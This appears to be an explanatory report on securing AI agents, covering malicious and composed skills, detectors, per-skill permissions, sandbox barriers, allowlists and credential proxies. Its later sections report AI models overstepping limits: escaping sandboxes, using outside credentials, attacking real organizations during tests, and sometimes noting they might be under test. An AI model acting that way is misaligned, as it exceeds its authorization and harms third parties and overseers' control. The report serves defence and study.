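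Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful behaviour to observe. A different model on a user's machine might carry it out. Other skills needed an online service or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few tests ran out of time. A malicious skill might also behave harmlessly when it detects a sandbox, as some conventional malware does. Ji and colleagues propose more realistic sandboxes, repeated runs and an agent trained to follow every branch of a skill's instructions. They accept that no test is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill might do.

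### How many flags would be correct

Most of the skills a detector flags can be harmless even if its false-alarm rate is low, because harmless skills greatly outnumber malicious ones. One marketplace had passed 40,000 skills within months of the skill format's release, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the skills in a 40,000-skill marketplace are malicious, and that the detector has SkillDetonate's 87 percent detection rate and 2 percent false-alarm rate.

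| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 348 | 52 | 400 |
| Harmless skills | 792 | 38,808 | 39,600 |
| All skills | 1,140 | 38,860 | 40,000 |

Only 348 of the 1,140 flags are correct, or about 31 percent. That percentage depends heavily on the assumed share of malicious skills. If the share were 0.16 percent, the figure Liu and colleagues confirmed in their large count, there would be 64 malicious skills. The detector would catch about 56 of them and flag about 799 harmless ones, so fewer than 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

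The two rates also come from different sets of skills, and the false-alarm rate is based on very little data. SkillDetonate raised three false alarms on 150 harmless samples, which were 50 skills in three versions each, so one or two more false alarms would have changed the rate noticeably. With a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, SkillDetonate would flag 1,584 harmless skills in the illustration instead of 792.

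These figures make SkillDetonate a poor basis for blocking skills automatically but a useful filter for human reviewers. Liu and colleagues had two people examine 762 suspicious skills by hand, so reviewing 1,140 is manageable. The computing time is also manageable, because a marketplace can divide the work among many machines. At about two and a half minutes per skill, SkillDetonate would take 71 days to check 40,000 skills on one machine.

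The 52 missed skills are the greater danger to users, because they would carry a clean result. Trail of Bits observed that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes. The attacker needs only one version to pass. If each attempt had an independent 13 percent chance of escaping detection, ten attempts would give about a 75 percent chance that at least one got through. Real attempts would not be independent, and a marketplace can ban an account after the first few.

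### Harmless skills that combine

An audit could judge every skill correctly and still miss harm that arises when an agent uses two of them together. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that pairs a skill that loads a program's settings, including its secret keys, with one that sends whatever data it receives to an outside address. Both are ordinary tools, and a reviewer who examined either alone would have no reason to reject it. But an agent that uses both for one task can end up sending the keys out.

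From 4,000 public skills, the researchers selected 560 pairs whose combined abilities would allow one of eight kinds of harm. About 98 percent of the selected skills passed each of three scanners. The researchers then ran the unmodified pairs on OpenClaw and counted a trial as harmful only if the damage occurred in the sandbox.

| Pairs and request | Trials that caused harm |
|---|---|
| Selected pairs, request with helpful hints, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.9% |
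| Selected pairs, request with helpful hints, GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% |
| Selected pairs, neutral request | 17.0% |
| Pairs related to the harm by topic, neutral request | 7.1% |
| Random pairs, neutral request | 3.1% |

The hints in the first two rows helped the agent connect the two skills, so those rates measure what an attacker could achieve by choosing both the skills and the request. The random pairs come closest to what might happen to an ordinary user by accident. Their rate of 3.1 percent is low but still worrying, because neither the skills' authors nor the requests were hostile.

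An attacker who could adjust the text of both skills would cause harm much more often. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted both, again with the helpful hints, the rate of harm rose to 73.8 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 32.1 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Between 92 and 97 percent of the skills still passed, depending on the scanner.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) also found that skills that posed almost no risk alone led to successful attacks more than 33 percent of the time when the agent combined them. On most models, endorsements of one skill by another led agents to install something harmful more than 83 percent of the time. Confusion about what the user had authorized raised the share of risky approvals from 15.7 to 27.0 percent.

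A marketplace with 40,000 skills cannot test every combination. Testing all of the roughly 800 million pairs would take one machine about 3,900 years at SkillDetonate's speed, and some harm may appear only when three skills are combined. Checking one user's installed skills is more realistic, since ten skills form 45 pairs, which would take about two hours to test. However, the table above shows that the outcome also depends on what the user asks for, and no test at installation can cover every future request.

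How much this risk affects users depends on the harness. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) assumes that all of an agent's skills share one session with nothing separating them, and describes this as a common worst case. Permissions, sandboxes, limits on network access and separate confirmation prompts for each skill can reduce the risk. These safeguards act while the skills are in use, when the combination of skills and the user's request are known.

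### Permissions for each skill

SkillGuard, which Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, applies least privilege to individual skills. It borrows from Android's permission system and works in four steps:

1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a list of what it may do. Each entry is marked "allow", "confirm" or "deny" and can carry limits, such as access to the project folder only.
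2. When the agent loads the skill, the harness adds these permissions to the rules for the session.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which permission the call needs and checks it against the rules.
4. If the call is a shell command, a second model also reads the command and any scripts it runs, and SkillGuard checks the permissions that they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

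Suppose someone has tampered with a skill for editing Word documents so that it also runs a "backup" script, which sends each document to a stranger. The manifest lets the skill read and write files but not send data over the network. SkillGuard blocks the script because it needs network access, whether or not the model has detected anything suspicious.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three agents on 50 skills that had malicious instructions added. Some instructions blended in with the skill's normal work, and others were obvious.

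| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% and 54% | 56% and 36% |
| Codex | 24% and 6% | 48% and 14% |
| Claude Code | 4% and 2% | 6% and 4% |
| All three | 35.3% and 20.7% | 36.7% and 18.0% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks. It blocks only what a skill's manifest rules out, so attacks that use the skill's legitimate permissions still get through. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need narrower limits, such as allowlists. In their test, every request for a permission declared in the manifest was approved. Attentive users might have refused some of these requests, but approval fatigue makes that hard to count on.

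With SkillGuard, Gemini CLI completed as many legitimate tasks as before, but Codex completed 8 fewer out of 41, lowering its success rate from 97.6 to 78.0 percent. SkillGuard also increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter on average.

The manifests in the test were probably better than those on a real marketplace would be. Two of the researchers wrote them independently from the clean versions of the skills and then resolved their differences. Pandey and colleagues found that skill authors on real marketplaces often understate what their skills can do. Enforcement would give honest authors a reason to be accurate, but a dishonest author could declare every capability, and the audit would then have to determine whether a calendar skill needs to read passwords.

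SkillGuard's results also do not show that it can stop harmful combinations of skills, because every attack came from a single tampered skill. Its rules apply to the whole session, so if one skill may read secret keys and another may send data out, an agent that has loaded both may do both. To stop the keys from being sent out, the harness would have to keep the two skills apart or track where the data came from, as CaMeL does with its labels.

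CertiK recommends enforcing permissions for each skill and running third-party skills in a sandbox by default. It warns that many people will leave OpenClaw's optional sandbox off if it interrupts them repeatedly or breaks common skills, which would make the marketplace's review their main protection again.

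## How a sandbox restricts an agent

Sandboxes address a problem older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be certain that it passes the data to nobody else. The customer can see faulty results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect, hide a few bits of it in the bill, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the pattern. Cutting the program off from every other program would prevent these leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical.

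The same difficulty applies to agents. An agent with no connections cannot leak anything, but it also cannot install a package or submit its work. A sandbox therefore leaves some connections open and limits four things:

- computing resources, such as memory, processor time and the number of programs running at once
- files the agent can read, change or delete
- network connections
- credentials within the agent's reach

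People sometimes use the word "sandbox" more loosely. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also applies it to simulations, practice ranges for cyberattacks and trials under a regulator's supervision.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out a developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. Without file limits, it could change system files to give itself network access.

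The harness applies permission rules to a tool call before the command runs, while the operating system enforces a sandbox as the command runs. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

### Kinds of barrier

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It carries out programs' requests, called system calls, to open files or make connections. If a sandboxed program shares a kernel with the host (the computer outside the sandbox), a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape. The table lists the main barriers, starting with those that share the most with the host. The speed and memory figures come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

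| Barrier | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Very low |
| Container | The kernel | Low |
| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel, reached through gVisor | Almost none for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
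| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | Starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |
| Separate machine | Only the network | A second computer, owned or rented |

Operating-system rules are the lightest option. macOS has a built-in system for them called Seatbelt, and Linux users can install a tool called bubblewrap. The rules apply to a command and every program it starts.

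A container gives a program its own view of the files, running programs and network. How much protection it offers depends on how it is set up. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network, makes the system files read-only, runs as an ordinary user and allows at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. A container offers little protection if it has access to the host's Docker socket, the channel for controlling Docker's containers, because whoever controls Docker effectively controls the host.

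gVisor intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can attack the real kernel. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service this way. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own. That does not automatically make it safer than gVisor, because the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its hardware can also have flaws.

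An agent that runs on a separate machine stays outside the user's own computer even if it takes over that whole machine. OpenClaw can send coding work to a throwaway cloud machine, which gets credentials that last ten minutes and holds no permanent ones. The short-lived credentials matter as much as the separation, because a separate machine does not protect an email account that is connected to it.

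### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the hosts, such as websites and online services, that a sandboxed program may contact. Anthropic describes how Claude Code applies one to shell commands:

1. The operating system removes the command's direct route to the internet.
2. The command sends its traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests.
3. The proxy compares the requested host with the allowlist, which starts empty.
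4. If the host is on the list, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise the command waits for a decision, or the proxy refuses if the user has chosen a strict allowlist.

The first step prevents a hijacked agent from bypassing the proxy. Programs usually find a proxy through a setting they can ignore, so an agent with another route to the internet can open its own connection. NanoClaw, an open-source system that connects agents to chat services, has this weakness by default, but its *Security model* describes an optional "egress lockdown" that closes the other routes.

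A harmless-looking hostname can also lead to a machine on the user's network, or to the internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's network proxy, which users have to switch on, blocks local and private destinations unless the user makes a specific exception. Claude Code's proxy blocks the credential address but allows approved hostnames on a company's private network.

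An allowlist limits which sites an agent can contact but not what it does there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function of that site. GitHub, for instance, accepts uploads as well as downloads. OpenAI lets its staff's Codex agents contact expected hosts, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Credential proxies

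A credential proxy attaches a secret to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never holds the secret. The opaque handles in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent work this way. The cloud version of Claude Code uses a similar proxy when the agent uploads code:

1. The agent's software sends the code to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the upload, for example to make sure that it goes to the assigned branch, a separate line of changes in the project.
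3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the upload.

Encryption makes it harder for a proxy to add a secret to an ordinary web request, because the proxy cannot read the request. One solution is for the proxy to decrypt the request, add the secret and encrypt it again, which requires the software in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Another is to give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request.

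On a user's own computer, Claude Code can replace a secret with a placeholder and have the proxy swap in the real value for chosen hosts. If the proxy cannot decrypt the traffic, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the secret does not leak. Similarly, if its credential store is unavailable, NanoClaw blocks the agent from starting instead of giving it the real keys.

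A hijacked agent can still misuse whatever access the proxy provides, so the proxy needs its own rules, such as the check on the branch.

### A specification for a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code and submit the fix for review. The agent needs the code, a few packages and a way to upload the result. The specification below describes a sandbox that encloses the whole agent. The processor, memory and process limits come from Anthropic's hardened container, and the other values are illustrative.

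| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Barrier | A small virtual machine whose only connection is to a proxy on the host |
| Computing resources | 2 processors, 2 GB of memory, 100 processes, one hour |
| Folders it may write to | A fresh copy of the shop's project folder, and a temporary folder |
| Hosts it may contact | The model's provider; the package registry, for downloads only; the shop's code repository, for uploads to one branch only |
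| Secrets the proxy attaches | The key for the model and the token for the repository |
| Secrets it cannot use at all | The live database password, cloud account keys and SSH keys |
| Discarded afterwards | The virtual machine, with its copy of the project, installed packages and temporary files |
| Kept afterwards | The proposed change, on its branch |

Suppose one of the packages contains a hidden script that looks for SSH keys to send to a stranger's server. The script finds no keys, and the proxy blocks the connection to that server. If the script tries to overload the computer by starting copies of itself, it is stopped at 100 processes. Anything it installs is deleted with the virtual machine. The script can still tamper with the shop's code, and the tampering would be part of the proposed change, so someone has to review that change before it reaches customers.

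Project folders often contain passwords in configuration files, so whoever copies the project has to leave those files out. If the test needs a database, the agent can start a temporary one inside the virtual machine and fill it with invented customer records.

Letting the agent work in the developer's real folder would be more convenient but would need extra rules. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can run small programs called hooks when a developer saves or uploads work. An agent that could write a hook could make a command run later, outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Codex and Claude Code keep git hooks and their own settings read-only inside folders that the agent may otherwise change.

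A link inside a permitted folder can also point to a file elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic, OpenClaw and NanoClaw follow such links to the file's real location before deciding whether to allow access.

### The whole agent or only its commands

The barrier can surround the entire agent, as in the specification, or only the commands it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. A sandbox rule that hides a password file from shell commands therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Google's Antigravity had the opposite gap, since the command line allowed access that the file tool blocked. Anthropic advises people who run Claude Code without permission prompts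 to put the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

A harness outside the sandbox can also make exceptions to it. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again without the sandbox. A tired user may approve, and if an existing rule allows the command, it runs again without the user's approval. A strict mode disables these retries.

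Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and no other component could allow a command to run outside it. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and kept code execution inside, so that the agent could still talk to the user and help find the fault. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the file and network access of any code the agent runs.

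OpenClaw's developers argue for sandboxing only part of the agent. If one program holds the credentials, the chat connections and the command line, putting all of it in a virtual machine leaves the secrets inside with the agent. OpenClaw instead keeps its Gateway and credentials outside and can run commands in a sandbox. NanoClaw avoids the same problem while still enclosing the whole agent, because it runs the agent in a container and keeps the credentials in a store on the host.

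### Defaults in four products

The four products' own documentation describes quite different starting points.

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | What the barrier encloses | Default limits inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands | Writes only to the project and a temporary folder; reads almost the whole computer, including credential files; new hosts need approval |
| Codex, on the user's computer | Yes | Commands the agent runs | Writes only to the project and temporary folders; no network |
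| OpenClaw 2.0 (August 2026) | No | Commands, with the Gateway outside | With Docker: no network, read-only system files, no administrator rights |
| NanoClaw | Yes | The whole agent, in a new container for each session | Only the session's and group's folders, plus read-only shared code; internet open |

Codex has the safer defaults of the two coding agents. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that the limits cover both the built-in file operations and outside programs such as package managers. The cloud version of Codex installs the necessary packages with the network on, then removes any secrets and goes offline before the agent starts.

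Claude Code's sandbox can be weaker in use than its description suggests. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it. On Windows, it works only inside a Linux environment. If the user has turned off permission checks, commands can contact any host not explicitly blocked, and the agent can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking. Many users turn those checks off, so using the sandbox without them may not be rare. Administrators can close all these gaps with stricter settings.

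OpenClaw's documentation describes its default as suited to a personal assistant with one trusted operator. But a trusted operator's agent can still read a hostile email, and a sandbox would limit that danger. NanoClaw, by contrast, is designed on the assumption that an attacker will eventually hijack the agent, yet it leaves internet access open because blocking it breaks some tools. Users who want a stronger barrier than an ordinary container can run NanoClaw inside small virtual machines, an option Docker (2026) introduced in March.

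### Scoring a sandbox in seven layers

A product can call itself sandboxed whether it uses a virtual machine or merely makes one folder read-only. The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed a common scale in 2026 and scored 26 products on it. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program inside can ignore or get around the limit.
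- 2: separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it during a session.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can relax it during the session.
- 4: the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, or the hardware keeps it apart.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust each layer. An on-off switch for the network gets 1, and rules that inspect each request get 3.

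The table shows how the coding-agent specification scores on the strength scale under the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. The last column gives georgebuilds's scores for Claude Code.

| Layer | Specification | Reason | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | The virtual machine has its own kernel | 3 |
| Resource limits | 4 | The host fixes memory and processors at the start | Not covered |
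| Files | 4 | The host's files are absent | 3 |
| Network | 2 | The agent cannot avoid the proxy, but the operator can change its rules | 3 |
| Credentials | 4 | The real secrets never enter | 1 |
| Control of actions | 2 | The proxy refuses uploads to other branches | 2 |
| Record of activity | Not covered | The specification does not mention logs | 2 |

The exercise shows that the specification doesn't require any record of what the agent did. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed because the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Tampered packages count as only partly addressed, because that threat requires at least 2 for files, network and records, and the records layer scores lower. Adding a log of every command would raise the records layer to 2, and all seven of the taxonomy's threats would then count as addressed. The hidden script from the earlier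 example could still tamper with the proposed change, so a threat that counts as addressed is not necessarily prevented.

The scores describe what a product can do when well configured, not its default settings. Under the taxonomy's rules, a layer scores at most 1 if the program can bypass it. Claude Code's option to rerun commands outside the sandbox looks like such a bypass, so its 3s for files and network probably apply only in strict mode. Its 1 for credentials may be too low for users who now replace secrets with placeholders, which the rules score at 3. NanoClaw's default network setting would score 1 because a program can bypass it.

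The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. For example, E2B, a cloud service, scores 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. A second product can provide the missing credential protection. This scoring assumes that the products work properly together, but sandboxes sometimes interfere with each other. Claude Code's Linux sandbox, for instance, may not start inside an ordinary container without a setting that Anthropic says considerably weakens the sandbox.

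Most of the published scores come from documentation rather than tests. The project provides a program that checks a sandbox from inside, but it cannot detect protections such as logs kept on the host. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder praised the strength scale but noted that the taxonomy has no layer for responses to a sandbox failure, such as cancelling credentials, and does not measure how quickly a person learns of a problem.

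### Blocked tasks, set-up and speed

Sandboxes save users from approving routine commands, but they also block legitimate work. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker does not work, and most database software cannot connect even to an approved host because it does not use the sandbox's proxy. Uploading code over SSH fails on a Mac but can work on Linux. Codex needs approval to download a package because its network access is off by default.

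Some sandboxes are harder to set up than others. Seatbelt comes with every Mac, while Linux users may have to install bubblewrap and, on some versions of Ubuntu, change a security setting before it works. Containers and virtual machines take more work. To run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a user has to list the folders it needs and the hosts it contacts to reach the model and sign in. A proxy that decrypts traffic needs a certificate, which some Mac programs may reject.

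Speed matters less for most tasks, because operating-system rules add almost no delay and Firecracker starts in a fraction of a second. gVisor may be a poor choice for building a large program, because the build can open thousands of small files. Anthropic rates the overall performance overhead of virtual machines as high, despite Firecracker's quick start.

Blocked tasks are probably the most serious drawback, because people often respond by weakening the sandbox. Claude Code users can exclude chosen commands from it, which then run with the user's full access. For example, a developer might exclude the Docker command that starts a group of containers. That command takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, so the agent could edit the file and use the command to do things the sandbox would have blocked. Anthropic lists an alternative called Docker Sandboxes, which gives the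 agent a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, so the developer doesn't have to make an exception.

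## What a sandbox cannot prevent

A sandbox can fail to protect its user even when nobody has weakened its settings. Anyone who reasons that an agent is safe because it is sandboxed relies on four assumptions:

1. Everything worth protecting lies outside the sandbox.
2. The connections that the sandbox permits are harmless.
3. Nothing outside trusts what comes out of it.
4. The barrier holds against a capable agent.

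None of these is true in general, but an owner can make each one closer to true for a particular agent, usually by giving up some convenience.

### Valuable things inside the sandbox

An email assistant needs access to the inbox. If a user runs OpenClaw in a virtual machine and connects it to their mail account, the virtual machine protects the files on the computer, but the agent can still delete messages, forward them or answer them badly. Summer Yue's agent cleared out her inbox using access she had given it, so a sandbox would not have saved her messages.

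The software consultancy Thoughtworks, which restricts OpenClaw on its own managed computers, argued in February 2026 that more access makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous, and that no sandbox removes this trade-off. Setting up a sandbox means choosing what the agent may have, and therefore what its owner is willing to lose. Testing an agent on sample code in an empty folder risks almost nothing, but an agent can't handle someone's correspondence without putting that correspondence at risk. Thoughtworks concluded that sandboxing is enough for safe experiments but not for agents that do real work, and it advised readers to keep agents away from sensitive data for now.

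Models have become harder to hijack since then, which makes misuse of the inbox less likely, but the sandbox contributes nothing to that improvement.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that passwords and keys kept outside the sandbox, behind a credential proxy, cannot leak from it. But an agent must read an email to summarize it, so the email's text has to enter the sandbox.

Owners can also misjudge what information they have left inside a sandbox. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described running OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Although the institute had taken initial measures to hide where the agent was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

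When an agent needs access to something, the remedy is to limit what it can do with it. The table shows three such limits for an inbox.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account, to which the user forwards only the messages the agent should handle | Reaching the rest of the user's mail | Misuse the forwarded messages |
| Read-only access | Deleting, changing or sending messages | Leak what it reads through another connection, or leave a message out of a summary |
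| Reversible actions, with deleted mail going to a bin the agent cannot empty and replies saved as drafts | Permanent loss of mail, and replies the user has not seen | Hide a message until the user looks in the bin, or write a misleading draft |

The mail service has to enforce all three, so they are permission limits and not part of the sandbox. A separate account works well for an agent with a narrow job, such as collecting invoices, but poorly for a general assistant, because the user would spend much of the day deciding what to forward.

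Reversibility should not depend on the agent's ability to repair its own mistakes. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, incidents of unwanted deletion had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and recovery was possible about half the time. The blogger considered this a large improvement but not enough to stop worrying about asking for deletions. A bin that keeps every deleted message for a month would allow recovery more than half the time, provided that the user notices the deletion in time. Disclosure can't be undone this way, because a stranger who has read an email still knows what it said.

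### Reach through permitted services

A network allowlist controls only the first connection. Once the agent can use a service, it can also affect whatever that service can reach.

Even a sandbox that works correctly does not limit an agent's code when that code runs on another machine. The agent that fixed a failing test in an online shop's code had a sandbox that let it upload to one branch of the shop's repository and contact almost nothing else. Many companies also have a build service that automatically runs the tests on every upload. That service runs on a separate machine, which may have an open internet connection and the keys for releasing new versions of the shop. The agent's uploaded code then runs under the build machine's limits.

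The same thing can happen within one computer if the agent can send requests to a background service with broad powers, such as Docker, a package manager or a database. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the company Pillar Security, recommends cutting off powerful local services unless a task explicitly needs them.

Permitted connections can also carry data out. Thoughtworks calls limits on outgoing traffic the most underrated control for agents, but warns that every domain on the allowlist is a possible route for stolen data. If the owner removes too many domains, the agent can't do anything useful. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the documentation for its managed agents, warns that an agent may act on outside sites in ways the user did not request, and may try another route when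 blocked. Anthropic also tells customers there not to count the model's behaviour as a security control.

The reply is to restrict both what the service will do for the agent and what the service itself can reach. For the shop's build service, that would mean three changes:

- It accepts uploads from the agent's branch only for testing, never for release.
- It holds no release keys while it runs code that nobody has reviewed.
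- It has its own network allowlist, as short as the agent's.

A company can make these changes to a service it runs, but it has much less influence over an outside service. If an agent uses a translation website, the company cannot inspect where that site sends the text, so it can only refuse the connection or limit the agent to text whose publication it could tolerate.

An agent's reach can also grow after an administrator approves a service. A chat service that was connected to nothing at the time may be linked to the payroll system six months later, without any change to the agent's allowlist. Anthropic therefore advises customers to review network permissions regularly. These reviews have to cover what each permitted service connects to, as well as which services are on the list.

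### Trusted output

The user wants the agent's output, such as a program, a spreadsheet or a report, to leave the sandbox. In July 2026 Cohen and colleagues reported that agents in four coding tools (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity) could get past their sandboxes. In almost every case they reported, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

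The companies behind Cursor and Codex fixed the flaws in their products. Google gave the two flaws in Antigravity a lower rating, as The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* also noted, because it judged them difficult to exploit. It reasoned that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing planted instructions. This makes an attack harder, but programmers routinely open other people's projects.

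Each fix closes one route. The general remedy is to treat files that an agent wrote as untrusted, much as a careful person treats an attachment from a stranger. Cohen and colleagues recommend several measures that together amount to this:

- The system records which files the user created, which came with the project and which the agent wrote.
- The agent needs explicit approval to create or change any file that makes other programs act.
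- Where possible, programs that process the agent's files run under the same limits as the agent.
- A monitor records when a program outside the sandbox runs something the agent wrote.

Pillar Security sells a product that does this kind of monitoring, but the other three measures do not require it.

Running the other programs under the same limits is probably the strongest of the four, because nobody has to recognize a dangerous file for it to work. Codex and Claude Code already stop agents from editing git hooks and the tools' own settings, but this protects only the files their developers thought of. Cohen and colleagues criticize sandboxes built on such lists because an operating system always has something that nobody remembered to block. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the editor's automatic helpers in the same virtual machine as the agent and copying out only reviewed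 changes.

This slows the work, and requiring approval brings back the fatigue that sandboxes were supposed to relieve. Records of authorship also become less clear over time. If a developer corrects one line of a 400-line file that the agent wrote, the file has two authors, and it is safer to keep treating it as the agent's until someone has read all of it.

People, like programs, can wrongly rely on an agent's output, for instance when a manager signs a contract because of the agent's summary of the bids.

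### Gaps that nobody knows about

A sandbox works only if its barrier holds, and the barrier can fail because somebody set it up wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described how Claude models reached the internet during security tests in an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

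A configuration error had left the internet connection open, according to InfoQ (2026), so the models got online without defeating a strong barrier. Their instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, and they treated every machine they could reach as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the target locally, it found the real domain and attacked it in four separate runs, taking credentials and data from a live database.

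In these incidents, the people in charge wrongly assumed that the sandbox blocked outside connections, and the models operated on the same assumption. A better-behaved model might have stopped when the target began to look real. Trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox before the tests began would probably have revealed the open connection.

More capable models are also more likely to find gaps in a barrier. Anthropic says such models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to be helpful. When an outside partner tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

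### Whether a model will use a gap

Anthropic has measured how often its models exploit gaps in a sandbox. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

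Two weeks later, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, described an Anthropic test of the same design, which is probably the one behind those figures. A Siren scenario works like this:

1. The researchers build a sandbox with a known flaw or a configuration error. They made 26 of these, ranging from light barriers to full virtual machines.
2. Outside it they leave something that would help with the task, such as a password, an important file or an imitation of an internet service.
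3. The model receives a routine maintenance job. Messages may urge it to search thoroughly or stress that the matter is urgent, but none gives it permission to leave.
4. If it does leave, it arrives in a second sandbox that is cut off from the real world.
5. The researchers record whether it looked or reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether any reasonable reading of the task could have permitted that use.

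In tests, four recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse, in which the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that the task allowed this.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files (figures published with Mythos 5.2) | Used them in a way no reasonable reading permits (Siren) |
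|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

These percentages measure how inclined the model was to use flaws in the sandbox. Anthropic put the flaws there and chose ones that were easy to find, so that the result would depend on whether the model decided to use them. A rate of 3.1 percent therefore does not mean that a sound sandbox would hold in the other 96.9 percent of cases. It also does not estimate how often Claude escapes in normal use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and switched off the safeguards that come with its products.

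The test also covers agents that leave the sandbox on their own to finish a job, not agents that have been hijacked. An agent influenced by a planted instruction might leave more often, because the attacker would give it a reason to.

It is uncertain how far the improvement will carry over to real work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 67 percent of scenarios, and the four recent models did so more often than the two older ones. Anthropic cannot tell whether the recent models held back because they suspected a test or because of their training. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this does not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026).

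Attempts to get out of the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when the researchers described it to the model and added six rules. Among other things, the rules forbade reading the host's files and using credentials unrelated to the task, and required the model to stop and report if it lacked something it needed. With these instructions, the recent models left the sandbox in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced attempts, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

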